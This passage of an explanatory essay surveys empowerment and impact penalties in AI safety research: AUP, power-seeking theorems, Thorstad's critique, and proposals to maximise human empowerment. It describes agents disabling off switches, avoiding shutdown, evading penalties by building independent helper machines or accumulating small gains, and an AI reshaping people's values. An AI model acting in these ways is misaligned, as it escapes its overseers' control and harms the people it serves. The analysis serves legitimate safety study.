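This was a substantial advance on the gridworlds, but the results varied a lot between tasks. The researchers also tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in. Agents with a simpler penalty, on every changed cell, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changed by itself, agents with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward. As the researchers increased λ, AUP agents became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

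### Problems with doing nothing, and with helpers

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee inside spills anyway, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling it. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but such a default is difficult to define without knowing the task.

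The penalty can discourage an agent from undoing its own effects when it should. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, the host described an agent that opens a door on its way out of a house, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes it. Doing nothing at this step would let the vase break, so closing the door counts as a change and incurs a penalty. Turner replied that the baseline of doing nothing should allow people to respond to what an agent does, but it treats the wind's effects the same way as people's responses. He didn't know of a clean solution.

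An agent could also avoid the penalty by building a second machine that acts independently. Naiff and Goel explain that AUP and relative reachability measure only what the agent itself can do, so the second machine can acquire resources without increasing the agent's measured abilities. This can avoid a penalty on gained ability, which is the part meant to limit power, but not a penalty on lost ability. Building the machine must not itself incur a large penalty, and the agent must not control the machine once it starts to act, but Naiff and Goel report that these conditions are fairly easy to meet.

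The host of AXRP asked why the penalty should concern the robot's abilities, when a broken vase matters because people can no longer use it. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason, since a designer knows what actions a robot can take but would find it hard to list or quantify the actions open to a person. He added that people can lose only a limited amount if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing.

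For language model agents, computing Qᵢ for every action is rarely practical. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. The method increases the penalty's weight after a violation and reduces it after safe actions. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the violation rate stayed close to the chosen target. However, the penalty now measures how differently the overseers score an action and a safe default, so it limits the agent's power only if the overseers can recognise that power. The method's guarantee also concerns the average violation rate, which could be low even if one violation was a disaster.

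Other researchers restrict such agents from outside. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes software guards that give each use of a tool only the permissions it needs, or block actions that would be hard to reverse. These guards directly limit what the agent can do, but somebody has to decide which permissions each action needs.

### Short horizons and caps

A designer could try to make empowerment a safer goal by shortening the horizon, which worked for the drone that looked only one second ahead. But a short horizon doesn't limit how far an agent eventually goes, because the agent recalculates after each step. An agent that can see only slightly better positions nearby may still gain a lot of empowerment over many steps, just as ten-step empowerment in the maze identified cells that were central to the whole maze.

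The same limit is risky in a penalty, because it leaves out control that takes longer to exercise. Suppose an agent can bring about 4 results within five steps, but a sixth step would complete a password and let it choose among 1,024. Its empowerment is 2 bits with a horizon of five and about 10 bits with a horizon of six. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), criticises empowerment for being "discontinuously sensitive" to the horizon. Turner and colleagues had earlier objected that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes actions. An agent could do far more in ten steps if each step were a whole command rather than a keystroke, since ten keystrokes may type only one short command.

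A cap on bits would reward the agent for empowerment only up to a limit. This would remove the incentive to go from 8 million options to 16 million, but not the incentive to disable an off switch. In the earlier example, with a cap of 3 bits, the agent's expected score would be 1.5 bits if it left the switch alone and 3 bits if it disabled the switch. A cap of 1 bit would reduce these scores to 0.5 and 1, and the agent would still disable the switch. A cap also wouldn't keep the agent away from the button for a million homes, which is worth only 1 bit.

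### Small gains that add up

Limits on each step also let small gains add up, even when the limit is strict. Suppose a designer forbids any action that would increase an agent's empowerment by more than 0.1 bits compared with doing nothing. An agent with 3 bits, or 8 options, could gain 0.1 bits at each of 100 steps and finish with 13 bits, or 8,192 options. It would never break the rule, because the baseline at each step includes the agent's earlier gains.

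AUP penalizes each gain in ability instead of forbidding it, but it divides the gain by the agent's existing ability, so slow growth incurs only a small penalty. Suppose that each action increases the reward an agent could earn on its one auxiliary goal by 1%, and that doing nothing leaves it unchanged. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for each action is 0.0067. After 500 actions, the agent could earn about 145 times as much as at the start, and its penalties total 3.35. Making the same gain in one action would have incurred a penalty of about 96.

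The SafeLife version of AUP did not divide in this way, so, ignoring discounting, slow and sudden growth would receive the same penalty. The designer could also set a budget for the whole task, an idea that Amodei and colleagues mention for impact in general. With a total budget of 1 bit, the agent in the first example would have to stop after ten steps. But the total would have to be measured against a fixed baseline, and the fixed baselines led agents to take the sushi off the belt and put the vase back on it. The stepwise baseline solved those problems by leaving out what the agent had already changed, which is also why it misses gradual accumulation.

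### Empowerment within a task

A designer could also let the agent seek empowerment only so far as its task allows. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, give a precise version of this. They compute the channel capacity as usual, but consider only distributions of action sequences whose expected value for the task is at least some minimum:

max I(A; S′), over distributions p(a) for which the average of Q(s, a) is at least the minimum

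In practice they choose a weight μ that determines the minimum in each state. The Blahut-Arimoto procedure then favours action sequences that are useful for the task as well as those with distinctive outcomes. They wanted to keep agents flexible in case the agents' goals changed, not to make powerful agents safe, but the method is a natural way to limit the drive for empowerment.

They tested it in a 9 × 9 grid in which each step towards the goal reduced the reward by 1 and actions sometimes moved the agent sideways. With μ at zero, the agent ignored the goal and had 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment on average. The distribution of actions that achieved this had an expected reward 1.78 below the best policy's. As μ increased, both figures fell towards zero because fewer routes were good enough. With μ at 128, the agent followed the shortest route and had no empowerment in most cells.

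Between these extremes, the agent could get stuck. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, where the agent would have few options, and the other routes were much longer. With μ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04, it went one cell in and stopped again. It reached the goal when μ was 0.17. Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe the stopping as caution, which could be useful if the goal might change, but a user waiting for the agent would probably consider it a failure.

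With a very large μ, empowerment becomes a tie-breaker that affects the agent only when several actions are equally good for the task. Whether this is harmless depends on what happens when the task is over. Once a robot has delivered the coffee, nothing it does affects the reward for coffee, so every action is tied. If it keeps running, it will then pursue empowerment without limit. To prevent this, the designer would have to end the episode or give the robot a task that never leaves it indifferent.

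All of these methods require someone to choose a weight, a cap or a horizon. Turner told AXRP that he had become less hopeful about impact penalties for very capable AI partly for this reason. Even if researchers built a reliable "impact knob", competing firms would each have a reason to turn it up a little further, and he expected someone to turn it too far.

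## Does every capable agent seek empowerment?

A designer could avoid these choices by not rewarding empowerment, but if the convergence claim is true, a robot built only to deliver coffee will still collect keys and guard its off switch.

### Animals and people

Evolution selects for reproduction, not empowerment, so living things offer a natural test. Salge and colleagues' behavioural empowerment hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. An organism could do this using a rough approximation. Salge and colleagues don't propose the stronger hypothesis that living things actually compute their empowerment.

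They suggest checking whether simulated agents that maximise empowerment behave like real organisms in similar situations, and whether the states people prefer, such as being rich, healthy and free, have high empowerment. They acknowledge that by 2013 no work on empowerment had settled the matter. They also describe the hypothesis that evolutionary adaptation raises an organism's empowerment. To test it, researchers would have to evolve agents for some other objective and see whether empowerment rose anyway. The 2005 sensor and actuator experiments could not show this because they selected for empowerment directly.

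The largest study of people, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with earth, fire, water and air, and combines two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game offers no external reward, yet the average player tried 158 combinations, and 563 players tried more than 1,000.

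Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce when combined with any other element in the game. "Human" can produce 83 and "alien" only one. This is a count of options one move ahead, not a channel capacity, but it expresses the same idea. The main rival explanation was that players try whatever they have used least. In that model, each element gets a score of

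√(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of moves so far and t is how often the player has used the element. An element used eight times scores a third as much as one the player has never used.

People were quicker to use a new element if it had high empowerment. The regression coefficient was 0.47 for people and 0.04 for simulated players who chose at random. People were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with high empowerment, and less likely to after moves that had merely succeeded.

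The researchers then had several kinds of simulated player take 200 turns each. Those that followed empowerment found more elements than people did, and those that chose at random or by least use found fewer. This shows that the strategy works, but the empowerment players had the advantage of knowing every combination in the game. To model what people might guess, the researchers trained neural networks on part of the list of combinations, representing the elements by word meanings learned from Wikipedia. They found that people used a mixture of empowerment and least use. In a version of the game without recognisable meanings, the effect of empowerment disappeared, presumably because players could no longer guess which elements would be useful.

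This is good evidence that people look for options when they can recognise them, but weaker evidence that they value options for their own sake. A player who only wants to discover as many elements as possible also needs elements like "human". The result about when players stop doesn't distinguish these motives, because a player who has just made "human" can expect many more discoveries.

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites two further studies. In one, adults maximised empowerment, and this was associated with "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery. In the other, children and adults used empowerment as a cue to work out what causes what. All of this evidence is about people, so the hypothesis about organisms in general has much less support.

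### Average achievable reward

A mathematical argument could cover agents that don't exist yet. Turner, who wanted to explain why preserving random goals had worked so well in AUP, developed one with several co-authors. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues define the POWER of a state as the reward an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

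POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s) is the discounted total reward that the best policy for R earns from state s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, which stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

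Suppose an agent has to enter one of two rooms. The left room leads to a single outcome, which lasts forever. In the right room, the agent can choose among three such outcomes. The rewards for the four outcomes are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The POWER of the left room is 0.5, the average reward for its one outcome. The POWER of the right room is 0.75, the average of the highest of its three rewards.

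An agent that knows its rewards will go wherever the best outcome is. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so the agent goes right for three quarters of the reward functions. (This figure matches the POWER of the right room only by coincidence.) The agent goes right because the best outcome is more often there, not because it values options.

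Empowerment also ranks the right room higher, at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, compared with 0 bits for the left. But an agent with no choice still has a POWER of 0.5, because POWER measures how well the agent would do, not how much it controls. POWER depends on which reward functions one averages over, whereas empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. The two measures can also disagree, as in the earlier comparison between two reliable options and three less reliable ones. The state with three options had less empowerment but more POWER, because the average reward from its best choice was higher.

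They also grow at very different rates. With n outcomes to choose from and rewards like those above, POWER is n/(n + 1). Going from 8 million options to 16 million adds one bit to empowerment but less than one ten-millionth to POWER. An agent that wants options only as a means could therefore soon have about as many as it needs, unless a few rare outcomes are worth far more than all the others.

### The theorems

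Turner, Smith and colleagues counted rearrangements of rewards so that their conclusion would not depend on the rewards being independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest reward is in the right room in 18 of them.

Their general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of possible futures. It applies if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling the states can match every future in the smaller set to one in the larger set. It also requires that the agent can't reach either set by any other action. Then, for any discount factor, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

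Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. If an agent that stays on can choose among several states to remain in, the theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rearrangements. Turner, Smith and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that plan far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Real agents are trained and rarely act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that choose in other ways, provided that changing the rewards can redirect them to different outcomes. For instance, an agent that always takes the second-best of the four outcomes also goes right in three quarters of the rearrangements. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that goes left whatever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate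 that changing the rewards used in training would similarly redirect an agent by giving it different internal goals, and that most reward functions would therefore produce policies that tend to seek power.

Krakovna and Kramar took training into account more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with the rewards it received in training, then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

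An earlier paper, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015), models when an agent would take resources from others. The agent adds up the value it assigns to each region of the universe. If it doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip the region of resources whenever it can put them to better use elsewhere. If it does care, it will still take the resources when they would produce more value elsewhere than the agent could lose from the worst change to that region.

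### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doesn't dispute the proofs but argues that these results give little support to predictions of catastrophe. His main complaint is that facts about agents' goals don't establish what the agents will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents will want power so strongly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. The theorem on shutdown shows at most that many agents would have some reason to stay on.

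He also questions what a count of rearranged rewards can predict. An agent acts on the rewards it has, and how it would behave if they were rearranged doesn't affect its choices. The count helps predict what real agents will do only if designers and training choose rewards almost blindly. Suppose somebody could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the moral values of these acts would rank one of the last three highest, but we wouldn't expect a reasonably decent person to do any of those three.

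Thorstad illustrates the problem by imagining that a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available outside, and by the same theorem, most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering Dreamland.

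If real agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because they would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then the number of states doesn't predict what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown fails too. The theorem's conclusion depends on how one divides the world into states. Empowerment has the same weakness, since an agent can get 20 bits of it from a screen full of meaningless patterns.

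This objection seems right about the counting. A defender of the theorems could still argue that shutdown is bad for most goals because an agent usually has to keep running to achieve them. That applies to counting sheep too, so an agent would want to protect Dreamland's power supply before going in. However, this defence relies on facts about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorems were supposed to make such facts unnecessary.

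Thorstad's other objections are less decisive. He argues that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against it, and that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. One could reply that the counting argument applies to any agent that ranks outcomes, however sophisticated its reasons, and that an agent may understand a moral judgement without acting on it. Thorstad accepts that someone might make the second reply, but says they would have to argue for it. Krakovna and Kramar's paper partly answers his complaint that the theorems leave out how agents are designed, because it covers only goals that fit the agent's training, but it still relies on an assumption about which of those goals the agent learns.

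Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that supports a narrower conclusion. Gallow found that if we assume little about an agent's designers, we can expect it to favour only preserving its options, preserving its current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. But disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

A weaker version of the convergence claim still holds. An agent that cares about what happens later usually has some reason to keep running and to keep useful options open, and leaving empowerment out of its reward doesn't remove that reason. How much power it would seek depends on its goals and on what else it values. Jacob Cannell applies the same reasoning to people's goals to argue for maximising human empowerment instead.

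### A universal agent

The theorems treat power as a means, but in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi claim to have found an intrinsic drive for it in a theoretical model of perfect intelligence. They start with AIXI, which considers every environment a computer could simulate, weighs each by how well it fits the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In 2023, Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which avoids searching through all future action sequences. It keeps a mixture of candidate policies, weighted by how well each predicts the agent's behaviour, and evaluates actions by assuming it will keep acting as the mixture predicts.

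Hayashi and Takahashi write the agent's rule as choosing the action a that maximises

Q(h, a) − λ ln [π*(a|h) / ζ(a|h)]

Here h is the history so far, Q is the expected reward, π* is the optimal policy, ζ is the mixture of policies, and λ is a weight. The second term is meant to draw the mixture towards the optimal policy. The logarithm, averaged over the optimal policy's actions, is a standard measure of how far apart the two policies are, and it is zero when they match.

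The next step uses the variational bound on empowerment, in which a decoder guesses an agent's actions from their results. The bound falls short of the true mutual information by the average difference between the decoder's guesses and the true probabilities. Hayashi and Takahashi set the true probabilities equal to the optimal policy and the decoder's guesses equal to the mixture. This gives

variational empowerment = empowerment − difference between π* and ζ

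with the difference added up over the steps. Earlier work had shown that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's over time, provided that the true environment is among those it considers. Hayashi and Takahashi take the difference between the policies to shrink to zero as well, so that variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment.

The algebra follows if one accepts the substitution, but the substitution is an interpretation. A policy gives the probability of an action before the agent acts, whereas a decoder gives its probability based on the result. If someone uses both positions of the lamp switch equally often, the policy gives each position a probability of 50%, while a good decoder, given the state of the lamp, gives the matching position 90%. In AIXI, the later history also records the agent's actions, so anyone who has it knows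 them with certainty, whatever the policy was.

The conclusion also depends on what "maximising" means. Reducing the difference between the policies makes the bound more accurate, but it doesn't increase the agent's control. Suppose an agent at the end of the five-cell corridor improves its decoder until the bound rises from 1.2 bits to the true value of 1.58. It has then maximised variational empowerment in that cell, but it has no reason to seek power by walking to the middle, where it would have 2.32 bits.

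The term itself also has a problem. Hayashi and Takahashi call it an established part of Self-AIXI, but they note that the original version sets λ = 0, which removes the term. Their appendix makes λ positive in one place and negative in another. A positive λ lowers the score of an action that the optimal policy takes 90% of the time and the mixture takes 50% of the time, even though the agent should be taking that action more often.

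The paper therefore doesn't prove that a perfect reward maximiser has an intrinsic drive for power. Its title makes a stronger claim than its abstract, which says only that the term "can be interpreted as" an empowerment objective. Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that getting reward often requires control, which is plausible but again makes power a means to reward. Their example of an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity is still a useful warning, because it would have reason to want more equipment and computing power even if nobody rewarded it for gaining them.

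### Rival principles

If a single principle governs all capable agents, empowerment is one of several candidates. Another is causal entropic forcing, which Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in 2013, and in which an agent acts to maximise the entropy of its possible future paths. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) explains that this entropy includes variation the agent doesn't control. Suppose one room has four doors the agent can choose between, and another has a machine that throws the agent into one of eight places at random. The room with doors has 2 bits of entropy and offers 2 bits of empowerment. The room with the machine has 3 bits of entropy but offers no empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues obtain a version closer to empowerment by counting only the variation in the path that comes from the agent's first action.

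Salge and colleagues call causal entropic forcing a kind of "proto-empowerment". If physicists could derive a principle of maximum entropy production from more basic laws, something like empowerment might arise in matter before life existed. That would be a very strong form of convergence, but Salge and colleagues report that attempts to derive the principle had failed.

The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for continuing to vary what it does. In its general form, the agent maximises the discounted sum of

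α × entropy of its next action + β × entropy of the next state

where α and β are weights. An agent that maximises potential empowerment can hold its options without using them, whereas an occupancy maximiser has to keep using them. It avoids death because a dead agent has no actions left to vary.

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent chooses actions it expects will lead to outcomes it prefers and to observations that leave little doubt about the state of the world. The preferences are built in, like an animal's need to keep its temperature within a certain range.

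Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, maximum occupancy and active inference are all ways of maximising variety subject to a constraint. This is clearest for empowerment, where the agent benefits from varied actions only if the later observation reveals which action it took. Active inference adds the constraint that outcomes should fit the agent's built-in expectations. Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy has a hidden constraint. Its experiments treat death as a state of zero entropy, but a real body disperses when it dies, which increases entropy, so a pure entropy maximiser ought to find death attractive. The maximum occupancy agent avoids death only because the designer has separated its actions from the rest of the world.

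The principles can still lead to different behaviour. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared all three in a 5 × 5 grid with food at two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, an agent that ran out could no longer move, and an agent had to visit a corner to find out whether food was available there. The occupancy agent moved between the two corners 13.3 times per thousand steps. An active inference agent with a similar lifespan and similarly varied actions did so only 3.8 times. The empowerment agent also stayed near one corner, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other corner was eight steps away. A ten-step horizon would have taken too much computation.

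All three kinds of agent went to the food, although none had a reward for eating. Their apparent convergence on survival reflects the choices of the designers, who made running out of energy end all action and gave the active inference agent a built-in preference against it. Kiefer's account helps explain how the principles are related, but almost any behaviour can maximise entropy under a suitable constraint. Whether a future AI would be dangerous depends on which constraint it has, and the account doesn't specify that.

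## The proposal to maximise human empowerment instead, 2017 to 2022

If options are useful for almost any goal, they are useful to people as well as to machines. A designer could therefore keep the formula for empowerment but apply it to a person instead of the machine. Human empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a person's next actions to what that person later observes. The machine chooses the actions that leave the person with the most control.

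Maximising human empowerment reverses one danger of the original objective, in which a machine maximises its own empowerment and people's free choices count as noise. Under the new objective, those choices are the signal, and any erratic behaviour by the machine is noise.

### A replacement for Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed maximising human empowerment as a goal for robots that share homes and workplaces with people. They started from the three laws that Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov thought any good tool had these properties, since it should be safe, do what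 its user wants and not break.

Salge and Polani argued that the robots of the time could not understand a word like "harm", and that even lawyers disagree about what it covers. The first objection is now much weaker. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) lists Asimov's laws among written constitutions for robots, and *Emergent Alignment* (2026) puts the laws in a language model's prompt and tells the model to judge whether an answer violates them. The second objection still applies, because a model that can read the word "harm" still has to decide what counts as harm.

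Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasted the proposal with top-down attempts to define how machines should behave. The proposal replaces each law with a channel capacity that the robot tries to increase.

| Asimov's law | Replacement | Channel from | Channel to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: protect people | Human empowerment | person's actions | person's sensors |
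| Second: obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | person's actions | robot's sensors |
| Third: protect itself | Robot empowerment | robot's actions | robot's sensors |

A robot that maximises human empowerment has a reason to protect people, because an injured person can do less and a dead person can do nothing. Salge and Polani simulated a room in which a laser beam stopped a person from passing but did not harm the robot. They computed the person's empowerment for each position of the robot and found that it was highest when the robot blocked the beam so that the person could pass. The benefit was large only when the person was near the beam. The person's empowerment was low when the robot stood right beside them, because it got in their way.

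Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it and to respond consistently. Suppose a person can make four gestures and the robot responds to each with a different movement. The transfer empowerment is 2 bits, and falls to zero if the robot ignores the gestures. It is still 2 bits if the robot goes left when the person points right, as with the rewired lamp switch. Salge and Polani accept this because the person can learn what each gesture does and use it as a command, although this falls well short of the robot obeying a spoken order.

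They don't claim that the three terms reproduce the laws exactly, or that they amount to a complete account of ethical behaviour.

### Companions in a dungeon game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had tried a similar combination in 2016, which they called coupled empowerment maximisation. As Salge and Polani recount, it controlled the player's companion in a dungeon. The companion looked two steps ahead, added up its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and a transfer term, and took the action with the highest total.

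In one scene, two enemies threatened both characters. The player had more health and could survive a hit, so the companion first moved out of danger and then killed both enemies. It also avoided standing right next to the player, where it would have blocked the player's movement.

The companion would not follow the player into narrow corridors, where it would have had few options, until the researchers added the transfer term. This term ran from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, the opposite direction to the one in the table. The companion also avoided the player's line of fire, because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers fixed this by having the model assume that the player would never take an action that reduced the companion's empowerment to zero. This "trust" assumption is reasonable in a game,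 but a robot that relied on it would wrongly assume that its owner would never switch it off.

### When the terms conflict

The three terms can conflict. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shut down automatically when a person came too close. A person just outside that range could stop the robot by stepping forward, which raised transfer empowerment there. The same ability lowered the robot's own empowerment, because one party's full control of something leaves the other with none.

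Ranking the terms, as Asimov ranked his laws, doesn't work. The robot can nearly always find an action that raises human empowerment very slightly, so if that term came strictly first, the robot would never consider the other two. Salge and Polani also imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. A strict reading of Asimov's laws favours letting the robots be destroyed. A weighted sum would avoid this result, but someone would have to choose the weights.

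They suggest that a long enough horizon might settle the matter. Losing every robot would eventually reduce people's options far more than a scratch would, so a robot that looked far enough ahead might preserve itself and respond to people simply to maintain human empowerment. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) makes a similar suggestion within active inference. Its robot starts with only the First Law and learns from experience that obeying people and staying in working order help it prevent harm. Neither paper demonstrates this beyond toy examples.

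In practice, the method also lacks a long horizon. Salge and Polani say that their robot might stop a bullet or a fall, but would undervalue environmental laws, which prevent later damage by restricting what people can do now. The robot also has to recognise people and model what they can sense and do.

### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a much larger claim. Salge and Polani offered a rule of thumb for robots, but Cannell offers an objective for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across the board. He presents the argument as a list of four statements, at least one of which must be true:

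1. Agents in realistic environments do not converge on empowerment.
2. Approximate empowerment is not useful as a motivation for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The only difference between a selfish and an altruistic AGI is whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first three statements, which leaves the fourth. A selfish AGI would predict possible futures, find itself in each one, estimate its own empowerment there and plan accordingly. An altruistic AGI would do the same with other people's empowerment. A commenter objected that all four statements could be false. That seems logically right, since an AGI might have some quite different motivation, but the fourth statement still reasonably describes two designs that somebody could try to build.

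To show that the altruistic design would be good for us, Cannell needs a stronger form of convergence. Let V(wₜ) be how much a person values the state of the world at step t, and P(wₜ) how much power the person has in that state. In the notation used earlier, he claims that

best plan for Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ γᵗ V(wₜ), as γ → 1

for a wide class of values V. If this is true, an AI can help a patient person without knowing what they value. Cannell adds that our values will change, so errors in an AI's model of them would compound over time. An AI that took this uncertainty seriously would end up preparing for a very wide range of possible values, which he considers equivalent to maximising empowerment.

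The theorems on power-seeking do not establish this equivalence. In the two-room example, a quarter of the reward functions favoured the room with one outcome, however patient the agent is. With γ near 1, the permanent outcome matters even more relative to the options along the way. Patient people may well agree on early steps, such as staying healthy and saving money, and still disagree about where those steps should lead.

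The argument from uncertainty is better, but it supports giving a person enough options rather than as many as possible. With random rewards like those in the two rooms, going from one option to eight raises the person's best reward from 0.5 to 0.89 on average, and further options soon add very little.

### Spending options

An agent that maximises its own empowerment would hoard a voucher, and one that maximises yours would discourage you from exchanging your voucher. Charlie Steiner, replying to Cannell, wrote that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, because he might use it up. Another commenter gave the examples of tourists who board a submarine and protesters who let others tie them to a tree, both of whom give up options on purpose. Salge and colleagues had acknowledged this limit for a user's goals in general, and here it applies to most of what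 people do for enjoyment.

Cannell replies that much of this spending converts one form of power into another. The submarine trip, for example, exchanges money for knowledge and a good story. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception. To handle such cases, he would have the AI learn people's short-term wants in the usual way and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why the title says "almost". He expects short-term wants to be much easier to model.

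The difficulty is where to put the boundary. Suppose your savings grow by 5% a year and your enjoyment is proportional to what you spend. Waiting one more year multiplies the discounted value of spending the money by 1.05 × γ. If γ is 0.9, the result is 0.945 and you should spend now. If γ is 0.99, the result is 1.04 and you should wait. The same calculation applies every year, so you never spend the money or enjoy it. A patient plan and a power-seeking plan do agree here, as Cannell predicts, but only because both postpone spending indefinitely.

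The critics also cited an experiment with a simulated lander. An assistant that gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment kept the craft hovering when the pilot wanted to land. Cannell blamed the short horizon, since a craft with limited fuel keeps more options in the long run by landing safely. The commenter replied that a longer horizon would bring back the hoarding.

### Other people, and bad uses of power

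Many people want things for others, and some would rather have less power themselves. One of Cannell's commenters pointed out that a person might want others to have power, worry about being corrupted by it, or not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo. Any limit the person placed on their own power for these reasons would lower their empowerment, so an AI maximising that empowerment would have a reason to remove the limit.

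Cannell agrees that maximising one person's empowerment could be a "tragic failure". His main remedy is to empower humanity as a whole, or agents more broadly. But people's options conflict, so somebody has to decide how to add them up. He isn't sure whether this requires a solution to the problem of government or whether it is enough to treat humanity as one coordinated agent. Treating humanity as one agent would hide the question of who gets the power, and maximising empowerment for a single person can harm bystanders.

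Even a person with good intentions may gain nothing from a high empowerment score. The same commenter imagined an AI that forces someone to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different universe, so the person has enormous empowerment, but they can't tell which universe an action will lead to.

Cannell had noticed a related problem. Each of us could transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to ourselves today by typing the right sequence of characters, but we don't know the sequence. Measured by channel capacity, that money is already within our reach. His solution is to count only what an agent could realistically work out how to do. This would probably also deal with the box, but the AI would then need a detailed model of how a person thinks, which is some of the work the proposal was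 supposed to avoid.

### Which person the AI empowers

An AI that maximises human empowerment could give a person more power in ten years by making them richer or by making them greedier. Steiner compares people's values to rivers and empowerment to the ocean they all run into, where people forget where they started. If the AI could change people's values, it would turn a kind person and a sadist into people with the same goal of gaining power.

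Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, didn't see how the formula would distinguish between two ways an AI could give a person more power later. The AI could gather resources on Monday and hand them over on Tuesday, which he considered good. Or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, which might also give them more power from Tuesday onwards, but which he considered bad.

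Cannell replied that a very capable AI would find it easier to create wealth itself than to turn a person into somebody who could. Cannell also argued that the AI would have to preserve the person's identity, because it couldn't compute their future empowerment without recognising them in the future. Steiner answered that identity would then be only a constraint, and the AI would still change everything about the person that it could without ceasing to recognise them. Its test for recognising them might also be quite loose.

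Cannell expects that the AI would eventually want to change our minds, and that it might want people to become computer programs and reduce the biological population. If it served only a few people, it might try to end reproduction. He thinks such changes would probably be in our long-term interest, but this assumes that power and values are equivalent, which the argument was meant to establish.

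The clearest conflict concerns people who want to give up all their options. The commenter JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if, after 500 years of a full life, she decided to die. Cannell answered that her death would conflict with the goal of an AI concerned only with her empowerment. He later argued that the same would be true of any ideally aligned AI, because people who want to die are suffering and would accept relief if they could get it. That may be true of most people who want to die, but another commenter noted that several countries permit euthanasia.

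### Getting an AI to hold the objective

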